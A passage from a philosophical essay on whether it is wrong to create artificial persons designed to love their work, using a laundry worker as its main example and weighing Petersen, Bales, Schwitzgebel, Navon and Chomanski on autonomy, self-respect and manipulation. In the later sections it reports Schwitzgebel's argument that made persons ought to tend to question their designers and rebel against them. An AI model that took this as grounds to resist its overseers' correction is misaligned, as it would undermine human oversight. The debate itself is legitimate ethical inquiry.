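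The first half of the dilemma is more persuasive. The launderer wants to clean sheets and her customers want clean sheets, so they seem to respect each other's ends, just as the shopkeeper and his customers do. The fact that her desire came from outside doesn't settle the matter, because hunger also comes from outside our reason, and a Kantian looks at what a person does about it.

As an employer, at least, the firm also passes the tests of consent that the locked laundry failed. The launderer can refuse to work, and the firm will stop if she does. But the firm arranged her answer in advance, which is still troubling. Similarly, a club chairman who would honour any vote shows little real respect for voting if he admits only members who already agree with him.

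Navon quotes the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's remark that treating people as ends also means allowing them "to want things that we don't". By this standard, the firm must leave the launderer room for ends that do not suit it, even if she shares the end it gave her. Parents who start their daughter on the piano at four can meet the standard, as long as they would let her give it up for football. The firm could meet it in principle, but Petersen expects the launderer to give up laundry about as rarely as we reason ourselves out of eating or sex, so she may have little room for other ends in practice.

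The test in Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) is instead whether the worker regards herself as equal to anyone else. He describes Cam, a sixty-year-old man who has tidied the student cafeteria at his university since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam stops professors for short intellectual conversations, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel sees no lack of self-respect in Cam's life, or in a robot that chose a similar life for similar reasons. Such a robot would quit if its conditions became bad, and would not give up its motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it.

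He contrasts this with Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants nothing except the good of the girl she serves. His more extreme example is another of Douglas Adams's inventions, a talking cow that recommends parts of its body to restaurant customers and then leaves to shoot itself. Both are entirely willing, but neither appreciates that its own life matters as much as anyone else's. Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants, and says he disagrees with the utilitarian on this.

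Exactly what the launderer wants therefore matters. If she loves linen, she can still believe that she matters as much as her customers do, and refuse to miss a friend's birthday to finish a late order. If she wants only whatever her customers want, she is closer to Klara. A Kantian can object to making people like Klara on the grounds that if everyone wanted only what somebody else wanted, nobody would want anything in particular. This objection does not apply to making people who love laundry, since a world full of them would be odd but not incoherent.

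Petersen's 2007 paper asks whether we could ethically use intelligent artificial creatures as unpaid labour. A launderer designed to crave laundry as other people crave food would be in a poor position to bargain, even if she had plenty of self-respect. If there were only one laundry in town, the firm could pay her nothing and she would still come to work. She would be pursuing her own end, but Liberto's point about exploitation would still apply, because the firm would be offering her worse terms than it would have to offer anyone else. The firm might therefore treat her unfairly even if it did not use her merely as a means.

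### Is a life of laundry good enough?

Petersen suspected that people object to willing servants mainly because the servants' lives seem unfulfilling. Mill held that the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling are more valuable than those of mere sensation, and that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. A launderer designed to want the work may seem like Mill's satisfied fool.

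The objection does not apply to every servant. Walker's robot nanny might find looking after children as fulfilling as many human nannies do, and a machine that made people to order could make some who longed to solve mathematical problems for us. The objection might not apply to the launderer either. If laundry is a lower pleasure because a designer built in the reward for it, then a person with a built-in love of philosophy would also be only a satisfied fool.

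Mill's test for which of two pleasures is higher was to ask people who had experienced both which they preferred. Petersen points out that a launderer who had seen a good production of Shakespeare might still prefer the laundry. Mill also said that when the judges disagree, the majority decides. This would have the strange result that anyone with a Person-o-Matic could turn laundry into a higher pleasure by creating enough people who prefer it.

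This is a real problem for Mill's test, but it doesn't show that the launderer has a good life. We would not ask people to judge a meal if somebody had designed their tongues to taste only salt. Petersen can reply that evolution shaped our tongues too, and that we are no more neutral than the launderer. If so, neither her preference nor ours can settle how good her life is, and we need another standard.

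Petersen also says that she could enjoy both kinds of pleasure. People eat and sleep and still read novels, and a launderer who had done enough washing might turn to Shakespeare or Mahler. This is a good reply if she has free time. But a firm that can choose between a worker who wants to go to concerts and one who would rather do another load has an obvious reason to choose the second. Petersen thinks it could be permissible to make even the second worker, because doing so adds a worthwhile life without replacing a better one.

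According to Navon, Petersen returned to the question in 2017 and argued that a good life needs four things: pleasures, desires, worthwhile goods and freedom. The launderer could have all four. She would enjoy folding, take pride in it, and be free to leave. She could also exercise her mind on the chemistry of detergents, the geometry of folds and the psychology of helping people.

Navon argues that no conscious being could live well if somebody had designed it to serve human ends. His argument, which appears in his thesis in Jewish philosophy and in a 2024 article in *AI and Ethics*, draws on Aristotle and the medieval philosopher Maimonides. Both thought that human life has an ultimate goal, and that reaching it requires wisdom about the world as well as good conduct. Aristotle held that the best activity is contemplation, and that we should live as far as we can by the highest element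 in us. For Maimonides, the goal is to understand God and the natural world as far as one can, and then to imitate God by acting with kindness and justice.

Geometry that serves only to improve the folding would fall short of this, since Aristotle warns us against confining our thoughts to mortal things. Navon also cites Maimonides, who says that God's commands would be pointless if something in a person's nature irresistibly drew him to a particular course or branch of knowledge. Navon thinks a built-in craving to serve would be such a force, and would deprive the servant of the chance to perfect herself, which gives a life its meaning. He quotes Moshe Cordovero, a sixteenth-century rabbi, who imagined a soul crying out to its maker because it had to come down into the world only to bear the world's burdens.

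The argument works well against a worker who cannot stop thinking about laundry, but less well against Petersen's launderer. Her craving is at most as strong as our strongest cravings, and hunger does not prevent people from doing philosophy. If three hours of laundry a day satisfied her, she would have more time for contemplation than most people who work for a living. She can also resist the craving, as Gandhi resisted hunger when he fasted. Navon defines an artificial servant as incapable of escaping its task, which makes his conclusion easier to reach but means that it does not apply to the worker Petersen defends.

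Navon has a better reply to the claim that there is nothing wrong with adding an imperfect life. Parents accept their children's limitations but do not choose them, and they try to give each child a good start. The firm would be choosing the launderer's limitations. Navon compares this with a rule in the Talmud against marrying into a family with epilepsy or leprosy, which a modern commentator explains as a way to avoid choosing a life of suffering for a child. The comparison is imperfect because the launderer is neither ill nor suffering, but it supports a more modest rule that a maker must not remove abilities that would enrich someone's life merely because they are inconvenient to an employer.

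The case against designing workers to want their work may be stronger for artificial humans than for robots. In 2007 Petersen considered the Aristotelian view that human beings have a particular function, and that engineering them away from it harms their well-being. He granted that this would explain very well why it is wrong to engineer human servants, but replied that robots have no natural function. A launderer made of human-like tissue may have the same abilities for friendship, art and thought as anyone else. If so, a life spent only on laundry leaves most of those abilities unused, and it is little consolation that she doesn't notice. Petersen could answer that she may not belong to the human species, since she has no evolutionary history. But it would be strange if her ancestry determined whether wasting her abilities was bad for her.

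### What Petersen would forbid

Petersen's defence comes with conditions that would make employing the launderer expensive. He is strongly inclined to think that nobody can own a person, whatever that person is made of. Customers could pay to have her created, as prospective parents pay an obstetrician, but payment would give them no claim on her afterwards, and she could quit.

Her employers would also have duties to her if she stayed and the work ran out. Petersen imagines that nudity becomes the fashion, in which case we would have to supply her with unnecessarily dirty clothes. Switching off an unwanted laundry robot would raise the same questions as human euthanasia. A firm that made a thousand launderers would therefore take on a lifelong commitment to each of them, and could not simply dismiss them when someone invented a better washing machine.

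Petersen rules out designing people who would have dangerous cravings, lead predictably miserable lives, or want to kill or inflict pain. He also thinks it would probably be wrong to make Adams's talking cow.

In 2011 he admitted that he sometimes could not shake the feeling that there was something "ethically fishy" about the buttons he defends. He compared the feeling to being afraid of a transparent bridge that we know to be safe, and he gave it little weight because such reactions have often misled people about those who are not like them. Bales replies that our judgements here can be reflective, and that instinctive sympathy has helped bring about many moral improvements. The reactions with the worst record mostly led people to care too little about outsiders. Unease about making servants is concern for outsiders, so that record is a weaker reason to ignore it.

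Petersen also said that we should err on the safe side if the controversy persisted, because the builders of such servants would have a strong motive to believe him. The controversy has persisted, with Bales, Navon, Schwitzgebel and Pruss all since arguing that it would be wrong to make such servants. By Petersen's advice, then, the firm should not press the laundry button yet, even if he is right that pressing it would be permissible.

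His defence applies only to people whom nobody is forcing to work. It could not excuse any historical slaveholder, because the people they enslaved already had desires of their own. It also would not cover a firm that tried to make willing workers but locked the doors in case it had failed. If two in every hundred disliked laundry, a batch of a thousand would include twenty people held against their will.

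Those twenty workers are existing people with desires of their own, and Petersen thinks it would plainly be wrong for a firm to replace their desire to leave. A manufacturer that had paid for contented launderers could easily regard that desire as a product defect and might be tempted to correct it. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright similarly described the desire of enslaved people to run away as a disease, which he called drapetomania.

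## Can a desire implanted by the maker be the worker's own?

Suppose a worker wants to leave the laundry, and the firm rewires her brain so that she loves it instead. Most people would say that her new desire was really the firm's. A worker created to love the laundry had no earlier desire for the firm to replace, but the firm chose her desire for the same reason, to make her work willingly. It is fair to ask whether she is running her own life when she comes in early.

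Mark Walker would have said no. He imagined a robot nanny that, as soon as it is switched on, hurries to your house and begs to look after your children. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Walker said that its makers were guilty of paternalism, because they had robbed it of a life plan of its own. "Paternalism" is not quite the right word, since paternalists interfere with people for their own good and these makers want to sell nannies, but Walker's complaint is clearly that somebody else has decided what the nanny's life will be about.

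Petersen replies as he did about the love of sculpture. He argues that if natural selection had produced an identical nanny, we would think her as free as we are, and he finds it hard to believe that a copy of her would be any less free. He suspects that people who object may be picturing brainwashing, in which someone overwrites a person's existing desires.

The reply works only if autonomy, like health, doesn't depend on how a person was made. A perfect copy of a healthy woman would also be healthy. But a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, because whether a banknote is genuine depends on where it came from. Bales tries to show that autonomy can likewise depend on where a desire came from.

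### A servant with little to complain about

Bales defines a servant as a being that is created to satisfy our desires or follow our orders, and that does so. The servitude is willing if the servant desires it and has no contrary desires, which excludes anyone who serves for wages or to avoid a beating. Bales writes about artificial intelligence but tests his argument mostly on human beings, and much of it therefore also applies to artificial human workers. According to Schwitzgebel, the paper is due to appear in the *Philosophical Quarterly*.

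Bales adds six conditions. The servant is about as intelligent as we are, enjoys serving, never has to do anything immoral, could leave at any time, has wanted to serve from the beginning, and has no desires unrelated to its service. Most of these conditions make it harder for him to show that the servitude is wrong, since they rule out misery, confinement and brainwashing. The last makes it easier, because it denies the servant the other interests that Petersen's launderer may have, such as swimming.

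Bales uses "autonomy" broadly to mean self-government. He does not think that every outside cause threatens it, or even that every maker does. He doubts that he would be any less autonomous if a god had designed him, and suspects that a maker could choose someone's goals without harming her autonomy if the maker had her flourishing in mind and left her plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue it. He objects specifically to creating willing servants, and concludes that there are strong reasons against it, though other reasons might sometimes outweigh them.

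Bales makes two assumptions about autonomy. One is that it depends partly on a person's relations with other people. The clearest cases of lost autonomy are slavery, controlling relationships and abusive employment, and a description of the slave's mental state alone would leave out the slaveholder's role. Bales follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought coercion and manipulation violate a person's independence by subjecting her will to somebody else's.

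The other assumption is that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. Bales supports it with a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student, while Beth is lax but thriving in her own way. The dean cannot stand Beth's laxness, so he hypnotises her and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. Ann seems autonomous and Beth does not, although they now want the same things equally strongly, so the difference must lie in how they came to want them.

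### The deferential wife

One of Bales's two arguments for his conclusion is based on self-respect. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who is utterly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. Hill thought she lacked self-respect. Bales adds that this lack damages her autonomy, because governing yourself properly includes recognising that your own agency has value and acting accordingly.

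A willing servant is more deferential than the wife, who presumably has some wishes of her own. The servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to drive because a human wants to be somewhere else. All its desires derive from someone else's in this way. We might call two people partners if they were equally devoted to each other, but the master's life centers on other things.

Such desires are also unstable. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), imagine a perfect robot butler, Jeeves, who adopts his employer's every preference. If the employer irrationally prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, Jeeves must share all three preferences. If the employer dies, Jeeves's desires have to be completely rebuilt, whereas the employer would recover from losing Jeeves.

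The wife's real problem may be that she grew up in a society that taught her women matter less, whereas nobody taught the servant anything similar. Bales grants that this may make her case worse, but he thinks he would judge a father who was just as servile towards his children in much the same way. Chomanski instead thinks the problem is that the wife is obsessive. But a chess player can be obsessed without deferring to anyone, and a servant's only wish could be a calm, mild one to please its master. If the calm servant seems to lack something that the chess player has, Bales's explanation is better.

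Bales says this argument applies to servants whose goal is to serve, not to someone who simply wants to do laundry. The firm could therefore escape the objection by giving its workers a love of clean linen instead of a love of pleasing customers. Customers would get the same clean sheets, but the worker could argue with a customer who wants too much starch, join a strike, or leave to open her own laundry without going against what she cares about.

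### Desires that nobody can shed

Bales's other approach concerns how desires come about. He holds that a person is autonomous only if her mental states developed with enough independence from illegitimate influences, such as hypnosis or a partner who manipulates her into doubting her own memory. But genes, parents and friends shape everyone's mental states. Unless he can distinguish these ordinary influences from illegitimate ones, he will have to say either that hypnosis doesn't undermine autonomy or that nobody has ever been autonomous.

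Bales considers two ways to distinguish the servant's desire from human desires. One comes from Mele, who distinguishes causing someone to have a desire from compelling her to have it. As Bales reads him, a maker compels a desire if the person it makes is practically unable to shed it because she lacks the psychological resources to weaken it much. Humans may have a few desires like this, such as those for food and warmth, but we also have many others that we can drop or that we developed ourselves. Bales's servant has only a deep-seated desire to serve, and nothing else in the servant's mind could ever counteract it.

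Petersen's launderer is harder to classify. He says she could reason herself out of acting on her craving, as Gandhi did with hunger, but Gandhi was still hungry. If the launderer can take a week off but cannot make herself want the laundry less, her desire is unsheddable in Mele's sense. The rest of her mind might still make her autonomous, including her interest in swimming, her friendships and the political opinions she has formed since she left the tank. Mele's account would also count against a maker who gave someone an unsheddable love of sculpture and nothing else, so it is not an objection to servitude in particular.

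Bales prefers the other view, that an influence is illegitimate when it disrespects the person's agency. Only an agent can show disrespect, so the laws of physics and natural selection cannot undermine anyone's autonomy in this way. Petersen's evolved nanny and her copy might be alike in every cell, but nobody designed the evolved one to look after Jack and Jill. Bales thinks a maker shows disrespect directly by making someone's agency serve the maker's own desires, as though she were a tool, and indirectly by creating someone who will not respect herself.

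This is a good answer to the argument from the copy, but it is less clearly a reason against making the launderer. Bales says that a person's autonomy suffers if she has her desires because they serve her creator's interests, whatever those desires are, which would cover the launderer. But his explanation of the disrespect relies mainly on desires that derive from someone else's, and hers do not. His case against making her therefore depends on the broader claim about the maker's reasons. That claim also seems to count against making Petersen's cancer researcher, even if she has a splendid life and can change careers whenever she likes.

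The broader claim also makes her autonomy depend on the directors' motives. Suppose two firms create identical workers for identical jobs. One firm wants cheap labour, while the other's director believes that people who love linen live happily. On Bales's view, one worker may be less autonomous than the other, and neither could find out which without reading the directors' letters. Bales can fairly reply that people are often ignorant of facts that bear on their independence. A worker with a kind employer might not know that he legally owns her. But his ownership affects what he can do to her tomorrow, whereas the letters concern only why somebody made her. If she read them, she would have good reason to feel insulted, but it is less obvious that she would have learnt that she was not running her own life.

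### What the dean did to Beth

Beth may be a poor comparison for the launderer, because she had a life before the dean interfered. Chomanski illustrates the difference with stories about a professor who wants a gifted student to carry on his work. In one, he slips a mind-control pill into her water, and she develops an overwhelming desire to become a philosopher. In another, he meets her at the start of her first year, when she has no idea what career she wants. Over time he instils a love of argument, a willingness to spend long hours on difficult texts and a "high tolerance for turgid prose". Then he steers her into graduate school with one-sided advice.

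Chomanski thinks the professor acts wrongly in both stories, but he considers the pill worse because it overrides capacities and values that the student developed without the professor. A maker of persons cannot do this, since a person who does not exist yet has no values to override. Chomanski concludes that making a servant is more like shaping the undecided student. His argument is about criminal law, and he points out that jailing a professor for bad career advice would be barbaric.

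The undecided student is still much better placed than the launderer. She arrives at university with eighteen years of experience, and while the professor is influencing her she also has other teachers, friends, and perhaps a mother who thinks she should be a vet. The launderer leaves the tank as an adult whose favourite occupation is already settled. The firm has not destroyed anything in her, but nobody else has had a chance to influence her.

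Petersen can use the same difference to resist the assumption about history. He could say that Beth is as autonomous as Ann once the hypnosis is over, and that the dean wronged the old Beth by changing her without asking. That wrong accounts for much of our horror at the story. But Petersen would then have to say that when Beth works until midnight on her first evening after the hypnosis, she is following her own wishes as much as Ann is, which is hard to accept. It is easier to accept if we imagine Beth twenty years later, after she has raised children, quarrelled with colleagues, thought about leaving and decided to stay. By then she may well have made the career her own, which suggests that what happens after someone acquires a desire matters as well as how she acquired it.

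A critic who rejects the assumption about relations can say that autonomy means having an independent mind, and that slavery takes away freedom rather than autonomy. Frederick Douglass wrote that after he fought back against the farmer whose job was to break him, he might remain a slave in form but would never again be one in fact. This seems a good description of him. The critic's view does little to weaken her objection to real slavery, which she can condemn for its chains, but it leaves her with less to say about a contented servant who has none.

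Bales also relies on the view that an autonomous person cannot have certain desires. Many philosophers think a person can want anything and still be autonomous, provided they have reflected on it properly, because otherwise a nun who has vowed obedience could be said not to govern her own life. These philosophers must then accept that the deferential wife is autonomous if she has thought hard about her marriage and still wants only what her husband wants. Some would accept that, and criticise the marriage as unfair.

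Bales admits that he may be projecting human needs onto artificial minds, which might not need autonomy or might have different needs from ours. This is much less of a worry when the worker is an artificial human with a brain like ours. Bales expects that if scientists were about to engineer a new intelligent species of living creature, people would see something morally impoverished in using that power to make mere servants.

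### A fault in the maker

In his 2019 article, Chomanski left open whether artificial servants are autonomous and tried to explain what is wrong with making them. He granted that on some theories they could be autonomous, since they might be able to reflect on their desires and change them, and that making them might leave everyone better off. He argued that their makers still show a vice, manipulativeness. He took the idea from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who follows Aristotle in treating virtue as a matter of getting the amount right. On her account, there is a proper amount of steering other people, and a manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others do what he wants.

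The makers of a servant arrange her mind so that only one career is realistic for her. They can be manipulative even if she is not manipulated, just as a man who forges a letter to break up his sister's engagement is manipulative even if the letter is lost in the post.

A firm might try to be less manipulative by weakening the desire. Chomanski considers a worker who would choose a life of service 80 times out of 100. His intuition is that making her would still be manipulative, but he also asks about 60 and 51 and admits that any threshold may be arbitrary. The firm can also make up for a weaker desire by creating more people. If it needs 1,000 launderers, it can make 1,250 people who are each 80 per cent likely to stay, or about 1,960 who are each 51 per cent likely to. Each person in the second group has a better chance of a different life, though the firm will owe 960 people a start somewhere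 else. The reason some workers leave also seems important. If a fifth of them go because they have thought about their lives and found something they prefer, the workers have more control than if the implant fails in a fifth of brains.

Petersen in effect answered this sort of objection in 2007, when he wrote that calling the making of servants vicious does little to explain why it is bad, because we would still wonder why it is vicious. Chomanski goes further by naming and describing the vice. But his description depends on the words "too ready", so we need some way to tell when steering is excessive. If the servant loses neither welfare nor autonomy, it is hard to see what makes the steering excessive. The natural answer is that her choice of career was hers to make, which is very close to Bales's view.

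Maciej Musiał argued in 2017 that intentionally choosing someone's desires before she exists is enough to impair her autonomy. Bales doubts this. Musiał's later article extended Chomanski's objection beyond servants and put the question of autonomy aside. Chomanski had by then described another kind of artificial person, made by a company for profit but with broad abilities and a life outside work. These workers could change jobs or stop working. Their first employers would pay the makers for training them, much as football clubs pay for young players. Musiał replied that the makers would still be manipulative, though less so, because they are paid only if the workers want to work and therefore design them to want it.

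Musiał thinks parents can avoid the vice because they can explain things to a child and try to persuade her, whereas a designer simply installs a desire. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, since parents shape a baby's tastes by singing to her and choosing her food long before she can follow an explanation. He proposes giving a new person no inborn desires, or letting an unpredictable process determine them, and leaving her able to change them later. But she has no more say in the outcome of an unpredictable process than in a designer's choice.

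He accepts that, on his view, even excluding a desire to make others suffer would be manipulative, but he adds that manipulation can sometimes be justified, for instance to prevent serious harm. This makes his position more plausible but weakens it as an objection to the laundry. If preventing cruelty can justify choosing someone's desires, a utilitarian will ask why giving her a happy working life could not.

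### Room to change her mind

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose rules for designers. They say that if we make persons who deserve the same moral consideration as human beings, we should give them self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those we might impose.

The second rule is useful for a case they find especially difficult. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft that spends its three-day life plunging into the Sun to collect data. It knows that its makers designed it for this, wholeheartedly approves, and dies in ecstasy. A person who gladly died to measure the temperature of a can of soda would seem to lack self-respect. Sun Probe's case is less clear, because it does not put itself below anyone in particular and discoveries about the Sun might be worth dying for. But it plainly lacks any opportunity to find out what else it might have cared about.

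Schwitzgebel uses this point against Petersen's comparison between artificial servants and people who choose to wash dishes for a living. A human dishwasher has had, or should have had, a long childhood in which to try out values and reject some of her parents'. Without a similar history, an artificial dishwasher's enthusiasm is much weaker evidence that the desire is its own. A firm that took this seriously would have to bring up its artificial launderers, or at least support them for some years while they travelled, studied and tried other work, before offering them jobs.

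The firm might not object if it knew nearly all of them would come back. But Schwitzgebel thinks nobody can or should guarantee the result beforehand. He wants made persons to have an actual tendency to question their designers' values and to rebel if people oppress them, not just an ability they would never use. A worker like this might come to love the laundry, as some people return to their parents' religion after years away. It would then be hard to deny that the desire was her own, even though the firm had put it there. But the firm would have paid for her education without knowing whether she would ever do the work.

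Schwitzgebel also argues, in a paper he still lists as a draft, that self-respect is good in itself. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror, recognise that each of them deserves respect, and then notice that one of them is you. It would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone does not count. The argument is persuasive about a servant who thinks everyone matters except herself, but it does not show that a servant who loves doing laundry is making that mistake.

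### Manufactured loyalty

There is also a political objection to creating willing servants. In a democracy, people are supposed to be able to challenge and change the rules they live under, not just be happy with them. Dictatorships often try to produce contented subjects. North Korean schools, for example, teach small children to love the leader, and some presumably grow up sincerely proud to serve him. Their pride is not evidence that the regime is legitimate, because the regime worked to produce it. A firm that builds loyalty into its workers would be doing the same thing more thoroughly, because it could prevent even the private doubts that a schoolchild can still have about her teacher.

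On this view, a town could be a democracy for its born residents and a dictatorship for the artificial people who work in its laundry. Giving the workers the vote would not necessarily help, because if the firm had made 5,000 of them loyal to itself, it might control the next council. If the town denied them the vote to prevent this, it would be governing 5,000 adults who had no say.

The objection is much stronger against loyalty to a firm or a master than against a love of linen, since a launderer who loves linen can still think the directors are fools and vote for a higher minimum wage. The objection also depends partly on the assumption that a desire's origin matters. Without that assumption, the subjects' devotion would be less suspicious. But a worker who cannot question the rules would still lack something that a democracy owes its members, whether a designer or an accident caused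 the inability.

### Are these objections Kantian?

Kant's idea of autonomy gives little support to the claim that an implanted desire cannot be the worker's own. For him, autonomy depends on whether she can act on the moral law, not on whether evolution or an engineer supplied her inclinations. If the launderer leaves laundry she wants to do so that she can keep a promise to a sick friend, she shows as much autonomy in this sense as anybody could. This is partly why Petersen could present Kantians with a dilemma.

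The argument from self-respect is much closer to Kant, who thought we have a duty not to be servile. A firm that made workers unable to see themselves as anyone's equal would be making people bound to fail in that duty. Bales's idea of respect for agency also resembles the Formula of Humanity, though he doesn't rest his argument on Kant and expects readers to fit it into their own moral views. Chomanski's objection is Aristotelian. Pruss does call some of his arguments Kantian. One of these, which he admits is the least principled, is that even if we set made persons free, we could hardly stop other people from enslaving them. A utilitarian could adopt that argument as it stands, because it is a prediction about harm.

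A classical utilitarian thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, but can still give weight to the other objections when they point to bad effects. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that servants have tended to die early. Jeeves would give his employer the last place in a bomb shelter. Chomanski worries that people who get used to designing servants may become manipulative towards everyone else. These harms count, but a careful maker could reduce them, for example by giving the launderer a strong interest in staying alive.

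Other utilitarians agree with Bales that autonomy is itself part of a good life. Suppose the launderer's pleasures are worth 40 and full autonomy would add another 20. These utilitarians will want the firm to make the worker whose life is worth 60. But if the firm will make only the less autonomous worker or nobody, the total view still favours making her. Petersen, himself a utilitarian, noticed that a Kantian objection can run into the same difficulty. He thought Kantians did best to say that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a life devoted to laundry has less of it than a life devoted to friendship and wisdom. But the woman with more autonomy would have been somebody else. Bales can answer that a maker wrongs a person by creating her without one of the central goods of life, which is Smolkin's view of the slave child, but a utilitarian has no obvious reason to agree.

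Schwitzgebel advises readers to start from the conviction that a world with a master race and a race of happy slaves would be revolting, and to change their moral theory if it does not support that conviction. A utilitarian will object that this assumes what he needs to prove. The conviction is also not universal. Chomanski reports that a large proportion of his students firmly support designing willing servants when they first encounter the problem. Schwitzgebel himself thinks we could reasonably set his rule aside if the only way to save humanity were to create one superintelligent person who would always put human interests first. A need for household help would not justify such an exception.
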